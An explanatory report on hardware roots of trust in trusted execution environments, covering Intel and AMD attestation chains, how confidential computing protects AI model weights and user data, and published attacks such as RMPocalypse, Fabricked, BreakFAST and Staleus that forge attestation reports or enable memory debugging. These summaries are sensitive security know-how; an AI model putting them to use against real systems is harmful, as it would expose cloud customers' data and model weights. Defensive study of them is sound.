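# Hardware Roots of Trust in Trusted Execution Environments: What AI Systems Depend On and How It Fails

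## What a trusted execution environment promises

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Software outside the region, including the operating system, should not be able to read the data inside it or alter the code that runs there. A TEE in a cloud server can also prove to a remote party which code it holds, through a procedure called remote attestation. Most mobile phones contain a TEE, which protects data such as the face template that unlocks the phone. More recently, Intel and AMD have added TEEs to their server processors, and the industry calls the resulting service confidential computing (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). Isolation and attestation both depend on a few secrets and a little unchangeable start-up code in the chip, which together form the hardware root of trust. The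 rest of the system relies on these being correct but does not check them.

The usual definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. It says a TEE gives "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view or change the data in use, or change the running code. The wording is deliberately cautious. The Consortium disclaims absolute security, and its stated aim is to make an attack by the machine's owner uneconomic or impractical.

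### Why data in use needs protection

Encryption protects data on a disk ("at rest") and on a network ("in transit"). It does not ordinarily protect data in use, because processors compute on unencrypted data. While a program runs, its data is readable in memory, and whoever controls the machine can copy it.

Cloud companies divide each physical server into virtual machines, simulated computers that they rent to different customers, and run them with host software called a hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's design by staff of a company that makes attestation tools, explains that a hypervisor can ordinarily read and write all of a customer's memory, choose which physical memory each address maps to, pause and copy the virtual machine, and impersonate its devices. Cloud companies restrain their own staff with background checks and access audits,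 but these measures don't remove the hypervisor's technical ability to do these things.

Cryptographic methods can compute on data while keeping it hidden, but they are still far too slow for large AI models. Allen and colleagues cite a leading system for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute jointly without showing one another their inputs. The system takes about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a language model with seven billion parameters. Running a model of similar size under NVIDIA's hardware protection slows it by less than 7%, but requires trusting the hardware's manufacturer.

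### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and the trusted computing base

In AMD's design, an encryption engine in the processor's on-chip memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory modules. The data is readable inside the processor package. Each virtual machine has its own key, which the hypervisor never holds. With encryption alone, a hostile hypervisor could still swap one encrypted page of memory for another or put back an old one. The processor therefore also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and the address where the page belongs, and it raises a fault when the hypervisor has changed this arrangement without the customer's knowledge.

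The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be correct for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the hypervisor and the host's operating system, millions of lines of code that the customer can neither choose nor inspect. A TEE removes them from the TCB. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, divides what remains into the manufacturer's part (the processor and its firmware) and the user's part (whatever runs inside the TEE).

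The size of the user's part depends on the form of TEE. An enclave protects one program, or the sensitive portion of one. Its TCB can be very small, but the programmer has to split the application in two and decide correctly which data belong inside the enclave. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software runs in it unmodified, but a single flaw in a much larger body of code can undo the protection. The terms are used loosely, and ANSSI calls both forms "enclaves".

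Five products matter most:

- Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions), which Intel introduced in 2015, protects enclaves; in its first version, according to Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, all the enclaves on a machine shared about 128 megabytes of protected memory.
- Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) protects confidential virtual machines.
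- AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) does the same on AMD's server processors, and is the first of AMD's successive designs to detect tampering with memory by the hypervisor.
- Arm CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture) is the equivalent for processors built on Arm's designs.
- NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, generally available since June 2024, extends the protection to the graphics processors on which most large AI models run, and encrypts the traffic between such a processor and a confidential virtual machine beside it.

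### A rented AI server

Suppose a developer has trained a language model and wants to run it on a server rented from a cloud company. Anyone who copies the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, has the model. The developer therefore stores the weights on the server in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on their own systems. The server starts a confidential virtual machine containing a program that can run the model. The program holds no secrets because, as ANSSI points out, the host loads it from an unencrypted image and could read anything in it. The developer releases the key only after receiving proof that the right program is running in a genuine TEE. A user with a private medical question sends it to the model only after receiving the same kind of proof. The developer and the user are both relying parties, meaning that each uses a report from the machine to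 decide whether to send it sensitive data.

AI companies have begun to work on such services. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for one, and in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic presents the work as a way to secure both its model weights and its users' data. Cohere, another AI developer, sells a version in which, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the model runs in an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights and, according to the AI security company Irregular, strongly recommends confidential computing at the top two, which are meant for models whose theft would be dangerous.

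### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation depends on a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration that the host loaded. A hash is a short value computed from data in such a way that any change to the data changes the value, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same value. AMD's security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, builds the measurement page by page as the virtual machine starts:

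*D*ₙ = H(*D*ₙ₋₁, H(*p*ₙ), *a*ₙ, *t*ₙ, *r*ₙ)

Here H is the hash function SHA-384, *D*ₙ₋₁ is the running value, *p*ₙ is the content of the next page of memory, *a*ₙ is its address, *t*ₙ is its type and *r*ₙ is its access permissions. Each value feeds into the next, so the final one changes if a single byte differs, or if the host loads the same pages in a different order or at different addresses.

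With the virtual machine running, the exchange with the developer goes as follows.

1. The developer's verification software picks a random number and sends it to the virtual machine as a challenge.
2. The program in the virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys for an encrypted connection. It hashes the public key together with the random number and passes the result to the security processor with a request for a report.
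3. The security processor assembles the attestation report. This contains the measurement taken at launch, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is on, the hash from step 2 and, as a rule, a chip identifier. It signs the report with its attestation key, a private key that no ordinary software on the machine can read.
4. The developer's software checks the signature, and then the certificates that link the attestation key to the chip vendor, whose root certificate it should already have on file. (Each vendor arranges this chain in its own way.) It also checks that the vendor has not revoked any of them.
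5. It compares the contents with what the developer expects. The measurement must equal a value that the developer computed in advance from the same software, debugging must be off, the firmware must be no older than a set minimum, and the hash must match the random number and the public key.
6. If everything agrees, the developer sends the decryption key for the weights over the encrypted connection, and the program decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

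The random number stops the host from answering with an old report. Without the public key, the host could forward a genuine report from the virtual machine, then accept the developer's connection itself and receive the key to the weights.

Step 5 is hard in practice. The developer has to be able to rebuild the software byte for byte, and a single timestamp left in a file by a compiler changes the measurement. Cloud companies also tend to put their own firmware into customers' confidential virtual machines. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud offering for confidential virtual machines let the customer verify every stage of start-up. The measurement covers only what the host loaded at launch, so it excludes anything loaded later from disk or over the network unless the measured code checks it. In the example, the weights are loaded later, so a user who cares which model is answering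 depends on the measured program to compare them with a known hash before using them.

The party that relies on the report can have another party check it. In the *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, a "Verifier" checks the report and passes its result to the relying party. Cohere uses an Intel service to do this. This is convenient, but it gives the relying party one more organisation to trust. Similarly, ANSSI notes that if the cloud company runs the store that holds the decryption key, the customer is back to trusting the cloud company.

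### What the developer and the user learn

Suppose that the root of trust is sound and that both parties check the report properly.

| Question | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|
| Did a genuine chip from the named vendor sign the report? | Yes | Yes |
| Which firmware versions does the chip run? | Yes | Yes |
| Which program did the host load? | Yes, as a hash the developer can recompute | Only as a hash, unless someone publishes the code |
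| Does the encrypted connection end inside that program? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the program free of bugs? | No | No |
| Has anyone broken into it since it started? | No | No |
| Who can touch the machine? | No | No |
| Where does the machine stand? | No | No |

The third row means different things for the developer and the user. The developer wrote or chose the program and knows what the hash stands for, but the user sees only 48 bytes with no evident meaning. If the source code is public and anyone can rebuild it to the same hash, the user, or an auditor the user trusts, can check whether the program keeps copies of prompts. If the code is closed, attestation proves that a particular program is running, but the user has to take the developer's word for what it does. Allen and colleagues give the example of a medical question sent over a perfectly private channel to a program written to forward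 it to an insurance company.

Most users will leave all this to an app, and probably should. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) tested short explanations of TEEs on 966 people recruited online. Participants generally answered questions correctly when the text stated the answer, but struggled when they had to infer it. Working out what a valid report leaves unproven requires that kind of inference.

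The last two rows concern the physical machine. A chip identifier singles out one processor, but it doesn't show where the processor is or who has physical access to it. AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative signing key whose certificates omit the identifier, because some of them don't want their machines told apart. Processors of the same model in a guarded data centre and in somebody's garage can produce reports that match on every point in the table.

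### The standard threat model

A threat model lists the attackers a design is supposed to withstand. For TEEs in servers, the main one is hostile software on the host. Designers assume that the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the administrators who control them are all trying to read or alter the protected data, and that other customers on the same machine may be too. Asad and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case specification, not a comment on any particular cloud company.

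A TEE does not guarantee that a program will run, since whoever controls the power switch can stop it, and it does not repair flaws in the program. Vendors largely exclude side channels from their guarantees, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing, power consumption or patterns of memory access, though they have added defences against some of them. They also exclude invasive physical attacks, such as opening the chip, disturbing its voltage or placing a device on the wires between processor and memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium, however, counts monitoring of those wires among the attacks that a TEE should resist.

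The threat model excludes physical attacks, which matters for a rented server because the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. The trusted execution environment is meant to protect a developer's weights from the cloud company's administrators when they use software, but not from a technician at the same company who opens the server. ANSSI therefore advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by the cloud company to choose another company or buy the hardware.

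The threat model excludes the chip vendor. The developer and the user both assume that the vendor built no back door into the processor, has kept its signing keys secret, and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. Asad and colleagues describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

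## What the root of trust consists of and what it assumes

Firmware can check the next piece of firmware before running it, and a processor can hash a program before starting it, but no earlier component can check the one that runs first. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) defines roots of trust as highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions and must be secure by design. More exactly, a component belongs to the root of trust if it could misbehave without leaving evidence that an outside party could detect.

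Strictly, all of a processor's circuits meet this test. A TEE adds a root secret, which the manufacturer fixes in each chip, and the first start-up code, which the manufacturer builds into the silicon and cannot change afterwards. Engineers often use "root of trust" more broadly. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), a study of AMD's processors, uses the term for both AMD's whole security processor and the small block of start-up code inside it. The narrower sense separates what the vendor can repair from what it can't, since most of the security processor's firmware is replaceable.

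### Measuring, storing and reporting

A root of trust has three jobs. It takes the first measurement, a hash that gives later measurements a reliable starting point. It stores secrets, or the keys that protect them, where no other software can read them. It also reports the measurements, signing them with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer.

The fixed part of the chip supplies the secrets used to derive the signing keys and starts the sequence of checks on everything that runs later, but it does little of the hashing and signing itself. On AMD's processors, replaceable firmware hashes the customer's virtual machine and signs the report. On Intel's, the processor hashes an enclave while loading it, and a separate enclave written by Intel signs the result. A flaw in the replaceable firmware can therefore lead to the same false report as a flaw in the silicon, but the vendor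 can fix the firmware with an update.

The root of trust is a small part of the TCB. AMD's SEV firmware, for example, belongs to the TCB because a bug in it can expose a customer's data. It is not part of the root in the narrow sense, because earlier code checks AMD's signature on it and its version number appears in the attestation report. A relying party can refuse a firmware version with a known bug, but it can reject the root secret or the fixed start-up code only by refusing the processor model altogether.

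People also confuse the root of trust in a TEE with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component found in most PCs and servers, often as a separate chip on the motherboard. A TPM has its own memory and keys, and the rest of the computer can reach it only through a fixed set of commands. As the computer starts, each piece of software sends the TPM a hash of the next piece, and the TPM can later sign a list of what it received. The TPM does all three jobs or contributes to them, but it doesn't isolate programs from the operating system, which can still read all their memory. It only records which operating system started. A relying party who accepts a TPM's report from a cloud server still has to trust the hypervisor named in it, whereas a TEE is supposed to make that unnecessary.

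### Intel's chain

Intel puts two secrets into each SGX processor, according to *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* by Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025, first published by Intel in 2021). Both are stored in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that the factory sets permanently. The Provisioning Root Key is used for attestation, and the Sealing Root Key is used to encrypt data that an enclave stores on disk. Intel keeps a copy of the Provisioning Root Key. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, older Intel documentation places this copy in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for holding keys.

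The chain from the fuses to the relying party has five links.

1. The processor derives a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from the Provisioning Root Key and the security version of its firmware. Only one program can obtain the PCK, an Intel enclave called the Provisioning Certification Enclave.
2. Intel derives the same PCK from its own copy of the root key and issues a certificate for the public half. Cloud companies download these certificates in bulk and keep them on a local server, so a machine doesn't have to contact Intel while it is running.
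3. A second Intel enclave, the Quoting Enclave, creates the attestation key. The Provisioning Certification Enclave uses the PCK to sign a statement that this key belongs to a genuine Quoting Enclave.
4. When a customer's enclave asks for a report, the processor writes down the enclave's measurement and adds a code that only the same processor can compute. The Quoting Enclave checks the code and signs the measurement with the attestation key. The result is the quote.
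5. The relying party follows the signatures back from the quote to the attestation key, then to the PCK, to an intermediate Intel certificate and finally to Intel's root certificate. As Sharemind's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation* explains, the relying party can download the certificates and do this without asking Intel for a verdict.

Intel's confidential virtual machines (TDX) use the same chain. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, notes that SGX and TDX attestation both depend on the Provisioning Certification Enclave as their single source of trust.

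The attestation key appears to derive from the other fused secret, the Sealing Root Key. On Intel's community forum, a user called Danko asked about a paper in which the attestation key derives from the Quoting Enclave's sealing key, and the reply traced sealing keys to the Sealing Root Key. Intel states on its support site that it removes all traces of the Sealing Root Key from its systems after manufacture. If so, the deletion protects customers' stored data from Intel and prevents Intel from computing a machine's attestation key. Intel could still forge a quote, because it can compute the PCK and use it to certify an attestation key of its own making.

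On a server with more than one processor, a program may move between processors while it runs, so it has to find the same keys on each. Johnson and colleagues describe how the processors agree on a random set of platform keys when the server first starts, often in the customer's own data centre. Each processor encrypts a copy with its fused keys and saves it in flash memory, so that the others can carry on if one fails. The platform's Provisioning Root Key also goes to Intel's registration service in a file that lists the processors. The service checks the file and issues the PCK certificates. The attestation chain on these servers therefore starts from a secret that the machine generated in the field and protects with its fused keys.

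### AMD's chain

AMD's chain has fewer keys and more firmware stages. Shen and Qin reconstructed it for Milan, the processor generation that introduced SEV-SNP, from AMD's specifications and reverse engineering.

1. When the server powers on, the security processor starts before the main processor cores and runs the BootROM, the start-up code fixed in the silicon. The BootROM can read the root secret in the fuses.
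2. The BootROM finds the next program, the bootloader, in a flash memory chip on the motherboard and checks AMD's signature on it. It derives a new value from the root secret and the bootloader's security version number, passes that value on, and locks the root secret so that later software cannot read it.
3. The bootloader sets up the hardware, then checks and loads the SEV firmware. The derivation continues with each component's version number, including that of the microcode, the low-level code that controls the main cores.
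4. The SEV firmware uses the resulting attestation key, which AMD calls the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, to sign attestation reports. The key is specific to one chip and one combination of firmware versions.
5. The relying party sends the chip identifier and version numbers from the report to AMD's Key Distribution Service and receives a certificate for the matching public key. An intermediate AMD key, one for each processor family, signs the certificate. The AMD Root Key signs the intermediate key. Asad and colleagues write that AMD keeps the root key in hardware security modules and uses it for nothing else.

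AMD's service can issue certificates for firmware written after the chip was manufactured, without receiving a public key from the machine. AMD must therefore hold the root secret or something equivalent. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) states more generally that a TEE vendor can certify an attestation key because it knows either the key or the secret it is derived from.

The two chains differ in ways that affect what an attacker can steal.

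| | Intel SGX and TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Key that the vendor certifies | PCK | Attestation key |
| Key that signs the report | Separate attestation key, which the PCK certifies | Attestation key |
| Where these keys are in use | In enclaves, whose contents lie in main memory | In the security processor |
| Where the chip identifier appears | In the PCK certificate | In the report |

The third row is the most important because, on Intel's processors, the keys used to attest to memory protection depend on that same protection. Sakurai notes that an attacker who can read the memory of an SGX or TDX machine can take its attestation key and forge reports. The same kind of attack on an AMD machine exposes the customer's data but does not directly expose the attestation key.

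### From a valid report to safe data

A developer who releases a decryption key after checking a report reasons, roughly, that the data is safe because the report verifies. Even if the program in the TEE is flawless, that conclusion depends on eight further premises.

1. *The root secret is secret.* Only the vendor can examine the factory process, and everyone else has to believe its account. Intel's support article describes the customer's problem as being "unable to validate" how the Sealing Root Key stays private from Intel, and the answer is a description of what Intel does. Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how AMD protects its root secret. Researchers can disprove the premise by extracting a secret, as they did on Milan, but a failed attempt proves very little.

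2. *The fixed start-up code is correct.* The vendor can review this code, and skilled outsiders can recover and study parts of it. A relying party can only believe that they have looked hard enough. In 2021 AMD acknowledged a flaw in the way Milan's BootROM decrypts firmware, but its bulletin contained no technical details. Nobody outside AMD could tell how serious the flaw was until Shen and Qin used it to run their own code on the security processor, which they reported to AMD in January 2026.

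3. *Each stage checks the next.* If the BootROM accepts a bootloader that AMD did not sign, every later check is worthless. Researchers can test this on machines they own. Shen and Qin cite earlier work in which AMD's first Zen processors ran firmware without a valid signature, and other work in which a precisely timed disturbance of the voltage made the processor skip the check. The relying party sees a list of version numbers and has to believe that the code behind them is AMD's.

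4. *Memory protection is in force when the machine signs the report, and remains so.* A measurement is useful only if the program then runs from the memory that the processor hashed and nobody alters it. Anyone can read the vendors' descriptions of the protection, and Intel's are frank about its limits. The first SGX processors kept a tree of counters and checksums that detected altered or outdated data in memory. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel removed the tree from servers because it took up memory and slowed programs down. The replacement still protects against hostile software. Against someone with access to the hardware, it doesn't detect altered or outdated data, and it keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the encrypted memory once, not while the system is changing it.

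It is harder to establish whether even this reduced protection works on a particular machine. One danger is an alias, a second address that leads to the same place in memory and so bypasses the access checks. Intel uses a spare bit in the memory's error-correction data to catch aliases that lead into protected memory from outside. It has no hardware that can detect aliases within protected memory while the machine runs, so trusted firmware looks for them at start-up. AMD's current firmware runs a similar check and records in the attestation report that the check was completed. The relying party can read that entry but must trust the firmware that wrote it.

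5. *The vendor's keys and certificate service are honest and secure.* A relying party can check that a certificate carries the vendor's signature, but not who caused the vendor's systems to sign it. The service also decides what counts as safe. Intel supplies certificates, revocation lists, information about the security status of each TCB version and the identity of the genuine Quoting Enclave. If Intel listed a flawed version as current, a relying party who followed the list would accept it. Auditors whom the vendor admits could examine the service, and customers can only believe the result.

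6. *The cryptography holds.* This is the best-tested premise. The designs use public standards, such as the cipher AES and the hash function SHA-384, which anyone with the skill can study. Most relying parties believe the specialists, as they do whenever they use a secure website. A sound cipher can still be part of an unsound system, however. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from current servers without breaking AES, because Intel and AMD use it for deterministic encryption: the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext every time.

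7. *Nobody attacks the hardware physically.* The company that houses the server can guard the building and inspect the machines, and an independent auditor can visit. The customer has to believe them, and in a cloud that usually includes the company whose hypervisor the customer distrusts.

8. *The report comes from the machine one is talking to.* If the report is genuine, the relying party can check alone that the encrypted connection ends inside the attested program, but not whose machine the program runs on. As Sakurai stresses, an attacker can therefore present a server in their own possession as one from a guarded data centre. The major designs all provide a chip identifier, but the relying party needs someone to confirm which identifiers belong in which building.

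A valid report is weak evidence for most of these premises, because a machine on which they are false can produce an equally valid one. Ordinary attestation is good at detecting a host that loads the wrong program or runs old firmware, if the root of trust works. Evidence that the root of trust works has to come from other sources, such as the vendor's record, independent research on the same processor model or inspection of the building.

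### Five kinds of failure

The consequences of a failure depend on which premise is false and what the attacker obtains. In order of increasing reach, the attacker can break the isolation of one TEE, make a machine sign a false report, steal one machine's attestation key, steal a chip's root secret, or steal one of the vendor's keys.

**Isolation fails while the report remains accurate.** The right program is running on a genuine chip with the firmware listed in the report, but an attacker can still read or alter the program's data. Checking the report cannot reveal this. The attacker gets whatever the program holds in memory and has to repeat the attack on each target machine. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret, a blockchain network whose participants run its software in SGX enclaves. They took a private key directly from one participant's enclave without touching Intel's attestation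 keys. They also extracted a signing key from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine.

Such a break directly affects few machines, but it can do a lot of damage. All of Secret's validators, the computers that run the network, share one master key, so the private key from a single enclave was enough to obtain the master key and, with it, the whole network's confidential data. A server that holds a complete set of model weights has the same weakness, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

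**The root signs a false report.** The attacker tricks the machine into signing a false statement without extracting the attestation key. Usually, the attacker wants the report to show the expected measurement while a different program runs. The developer's checks then succeed, and the developer sends the decryption key to a program the attacker wrote, so the attacker doesn't need to extract secrets from the legitimate program. The attacker still needs the compromised machine for each new report, and can no longer produce them once the vendor or operator fixes the flaw.

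If one machine's attestation key leaks, the attacker can write reports on any computer, even one with no TEE. They insert the measurement that the developer expects, the developer's random number and the hash of their own public key, then sign the report with the leaked key. Every step of the developer's verification succeeds. The encrypted connection ends at the attacker's computer, which receives the key to the weights. The attacker still has to get the developer to connect to that computer, but a hostile cloud company can do this because it controls the route to its own servers.

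Stealing a PCK has the same effect on Intel's processors and is more convenient, because the thief can certify any number of attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK from a machine that Intel's attestation rated "UpToDate", its best status, and used it to sign arbitrary SGX and TDX reports. Intel describes successful attestation as showing that software runs inside an enclave on a fully updated system at the latest security level. The forged reports met every formal requirement for successful attestation, although the software was not running in an enclave.

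If a relying party accepts any genuine chip, an attacker can forge reports for it with a key stolen from any machine, including one bought for the purpose. The vendor's certificate ties the stolen key to a particular chip identifier, as Sakurai notes, so every forged report appears to come from the same chip. A relying party who accepts only listed chips can refuse reports from a chip that is not on the list, and the vendor can revoke the stolen key's certificate once the theft becomes known.

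**A chip's root secret leaks.** An attestation key on a current processor belongs to one combination of firmware versions, and an update replaces it. The root secret produces the keys for every combination. Whoever has it can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions the vendor hasn't written yet, so updating the firmware doesn't help. Shen and Qin demonstrated this on AMD's Milan processors using only software. Their attack ran code on old firmware, then exploited fuses that AMD had protected against reading but not correctly against writing.

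According to heise online, a researcher named Ermolov read out an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake Celerons, a line of inexpensive PC processors, though heise considered an attack unlikely. Forged reports still carry the identifier of the chip whose secret was extracted, so the vendor can revoke that chip. But if the method works on every processor of the same model, revoking the chips known to be affected leaves the rest open to the same attack.

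Someone with the private key behind Intel's or AMD's root certificate could certify attestation keys for chips that never existed, with any identifier and firmware version, without attacking a processor. An intermediate AMD key would give the same power over one processor family. Someone who copied Intel's store of Provisioning Root Keys could impersonate any chip whose key was in it. Lists of acceptable identifiers would no longer help, because the attacker could issue a certificate for an identifier on the list. Revocation also depends on the vendor's signature, so if a root key leaked, every relying party would have to get a new root certificate by another route and install it. A vendor could produce the same forgeries itself, by choice or because a government compelled it.

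## False reports from a machine whose keys are intact

An attestation report is only as accurate as the records the security processor compiles it from. On AMD's processors, those records sit in main memory, on a page that the hypervisor must not be able to change. If the hypervisor does change it, the security processor signs false statements with a genuine key, and every signature and certificate still verifies.

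Researchers at ETH Zurich published four software-only attacks on these records in 2025 and 2026, all against AMD SEV-SNP. Three of the attacks produced valid reports for a program other than the one running, and all four enabled a debugging function that lets the host read a customer's memory.

### The Reverse Map Table

AMD's Reverse Map Table (RMP) records who owns each page of memory. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) shows why AMD needed it, using the example of two functions in a customer's program. One checks a login and returns zero if it succeeds, and the other always returns zero. On AMD's earlier designs, the hypervisor controlled the mapping from the customer's addresses to physical memory, so it could swap the two functions' pages even though it could not read them. When the program called the login check, it would run the other function instead and let anyone in.

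The RMP has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. The processor checks the entry before allowing a memory access, so a swapped page causes a fault, as does any attempt by the hypervisor to write to a customer's page. The hypervisor still has legitimate reasons to move pages. It can make some changes to the table with a special instruction, which AMD's microcode restricts, and it has to request the rest from the security processor.

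A server with four terabytes of memory needs a table of 16 gigabytes, far too large to keep on the chip. AMD therefore stores the table in main memory, where the entries that cover the table's own pages mark them as off limits to the hypervisor. Until those entries hold the right values, the hypervisor can write to the region freely, because it sets the memory aside. The security processor has to block all other writes, fill in the table and switch on the checks, without leaving a gap between one protection and the next.

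A gap is serious because one wrong entry is enough. Each entry is 1/256 the size of the page it covers. If the table starts at address *S*, then, ignoring a short header, the entry for the page at address *x* lies at *S* + *x*/256. Somewhere in the table there is an entry that lies on the very page it covers, near the address where

*x* = *S* + *x*/256, that is, *x* = 256*S*/255.

An attacker who changes this entry to mark the page as the hypervisor's own can write to all the other entries on the page. Those entries cover the neighbouring pages of the table, so the attacker can continue from page to page until the whole table is writable.

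### From a writable table to a false report

The most important page for a relying party is the guest context page, where the security processor keeps its records about one confidential virtual machine, including the launch measurement and the debug setting. The security processor encrypts this page with a key that it generates each time the server starts, but it doesn't check whether the encrypted contents have changed. The check is unnecessary if the RMP works, because nobody else can write to the page. Once Schlüter and Shinde could write to the RMP, they could misuse the page in two ways.

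One attack turns on debugging. Developers can start a confidential virtual machine in a debug mode, in which the security processor decrypts its memory for the hypervisor on request. A single bit on the encrypted context page controls this mode. An attacker who alters the page can't choose what it will decrypt to, but the result is effectively random, so the bit has the desired value half the time and the attacker can keep trying. The chance of success after *n* attempts is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9% after ten, which took Schlüter and Shinde at most 7.2 milliseconds. The attacker waits until the customer has received a truthful report with debugging off, then flips the bit and reads the memory. Requesting another report later doesn't help much, because the attacker can put the original page back.

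The attacker can also replace the measurement. The attacker starts the program that the customer expects, copies its encrypted measurement from the context page and then starts a modified program. Just before the security processor compiles the report, the attacker pastes the old measurement over the new one. The key that encrypts the measurement has not changed since the server started, so the copy decrypts correctly. In the example of the rented AI server, the developer would then release the decryption key to the modified program.

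The debugging attack breaks isolation after the machine has signed a true report, whereas the replacement makes the report false from the start. Both depend on the missing integrity check as much as on the RMP.

### RMPocalypse

According to AMD's published firmware source code, two barriers protect the RMP during initialisation. One should stop the main processor cores from writing to the table, and the other stops writes at the memory controller. Schlüter and Shinde tested this protection by having one core write continually to the start of the table while the security processor was filling it in, and their value was still there at the end.

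The researchers first suspected that the security processor and the main cores did not keep a consistent view of memory, which comments in AMD's code seemed to suggest, but an experiment on an older processor made this unlikely. When they repeated the write with caching turned off, it failed, so the barrier at the memory controller was working. They concluded by elimination that the cores had no active barrier. A core could therefore place a false entry in its cache, the small fast memory inside the processor, which the memory controller does not guard. After initialisation finished and the security processor lifted the remaining barrier, the cache wrote the false entry back to memory, over the correct one.

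The attacker needs to control the hypervisor and be able to start confidential virtual machines, and every cloud company can do both. The attack worked on one processor from each of AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations, launched between 2021 and 2024. Besides the debugging and measurement attacks, the researchers inserted their own code into a customer's operating system and restored a running machine's registers to an earlier state.

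According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD described the flaw as a race condition and released fixes. Its severity score was 5.9 out of 10, so a customer who sorts security notices by score would rank it fairly low, although the attack defeats everything SEV-SNP adds to plain encryption.

### Attacks through the interconnect

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips and joins them with an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. The interconnect uses the address in each request to route it to memory or to a device such as a USB controller. Motherboards differ in what they connect, so the motherboard's start-up firmware (UEFI) sets many of these routes. AMD places this firmware outside the TCB, but the security processor's own requests to main memory travel through the same interconnect.

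**Fabricked** (CVE-2025-54510) misdirects those requests. The security processor sets the routes to memory before the main cores start, and software on those cores cannot change them. The motherboard's firmware sets the routes to devices and should then have the security processor lock those routes too. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) modified a commercial motherboard's firmware to skip this step. The server still started normally with SEV-SNP enabled, because the security processor did not check that the device routes were locked.

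A second flaw made this useful to an attacker. The interconnect follows the memory routes for memory requests from the main cores, but it checked the device routes first for requests from the security processor. The hypervisor could therefore create a device route that covered the RMP's addresses and led nowhere. When the security processor then tried to initialise the table, the interconnect discarded every write. The memory still held whatever the hypervisor had put there, yet the procedure finished without an error.

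The attacker in this case has to control both the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware. Some boards accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, which would keep out an ordinary intruder. But under AMD's threat model, the manufacturer is untrusted too, and cloud companies often have their own boards.

Schlüter and colleagues tested a single Zen 5 processor. They had no suitable board for older generations, and they did not try the attack on rented cloud machines because they feared disabling them. In 1,006 runs, they needed 1.97 attempts on average to switch on debugging, and never more than 21. The average run took 1.59 milliseconds. Replacing the measurement worked every time. The flaw probably affects other processors too, since AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists corrected firmware for Zen 4 server processors and for embedded versions of Zen 3. AMD dates the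 Zen 5 fix to 26 November 2025.

**BreakFAST** requires only control of the hypervisor. The interconnect gives each request a privilege level, from 0 for the security processor to 7 for ordinary software on the main cores. A hypervisor at level 7 can't write to the sensitive settings of the chip's internal components, but it can choose the address at which a component appears. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) moved a component to an address that already belonged to the memory of their own confidential virtual machine, then had the security processor perform a routine operation on that memory. The security processor's writes, made at level 0, the highest privilege on the chip, went to the component instead. This is a confused deputy attack, in which someone without a privilege gets a program that has it to act on their behalf.

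One undocumented component, FASTREG, gave the researchers access to the network that controls the interconnect. They used this access to switch off the SEV-SNP checks in the unit that handles device access to memory. Devices under the hypervisor's control could then read and write protected pages, regardless of the ownership recorded in the RMP. The researchers forged reports and enabled debugging on Zen 4 and Zen 5 with complete reliability, in 1 to 25 milliseconds.

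**Staleus** makes the security processor read outdated data from main memory. Normally, when the security processor reads from main memory, the hardware first checks the main cores' caches for a newer version. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a setting that lets the hypervisor disable this check. A core can also undo what the security processor has written by emptying its own cache afterwards. The researchers used this method to forge a guest context page, again on Zen 4 and Zen 5. They enabled debugging on a machine that had already passed attestation, inserted code, and biased the random number generator of the customer's Linux system. An operating system makes encryption keys from such numbers, so a biased generator could make later keys easier to guess.

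| Attack | Attacker controls | Tested on | Success rate | What the researchers showed | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | 100%, with retries | Debugging, false measurement, inserted code, restored old state | Fixes (CVE-2025-0033) |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Zen 5 | 100%, with retries for debugging | Debugging, false measurement | Fixed firmware from November 2025 (CVE-2025-54510) |
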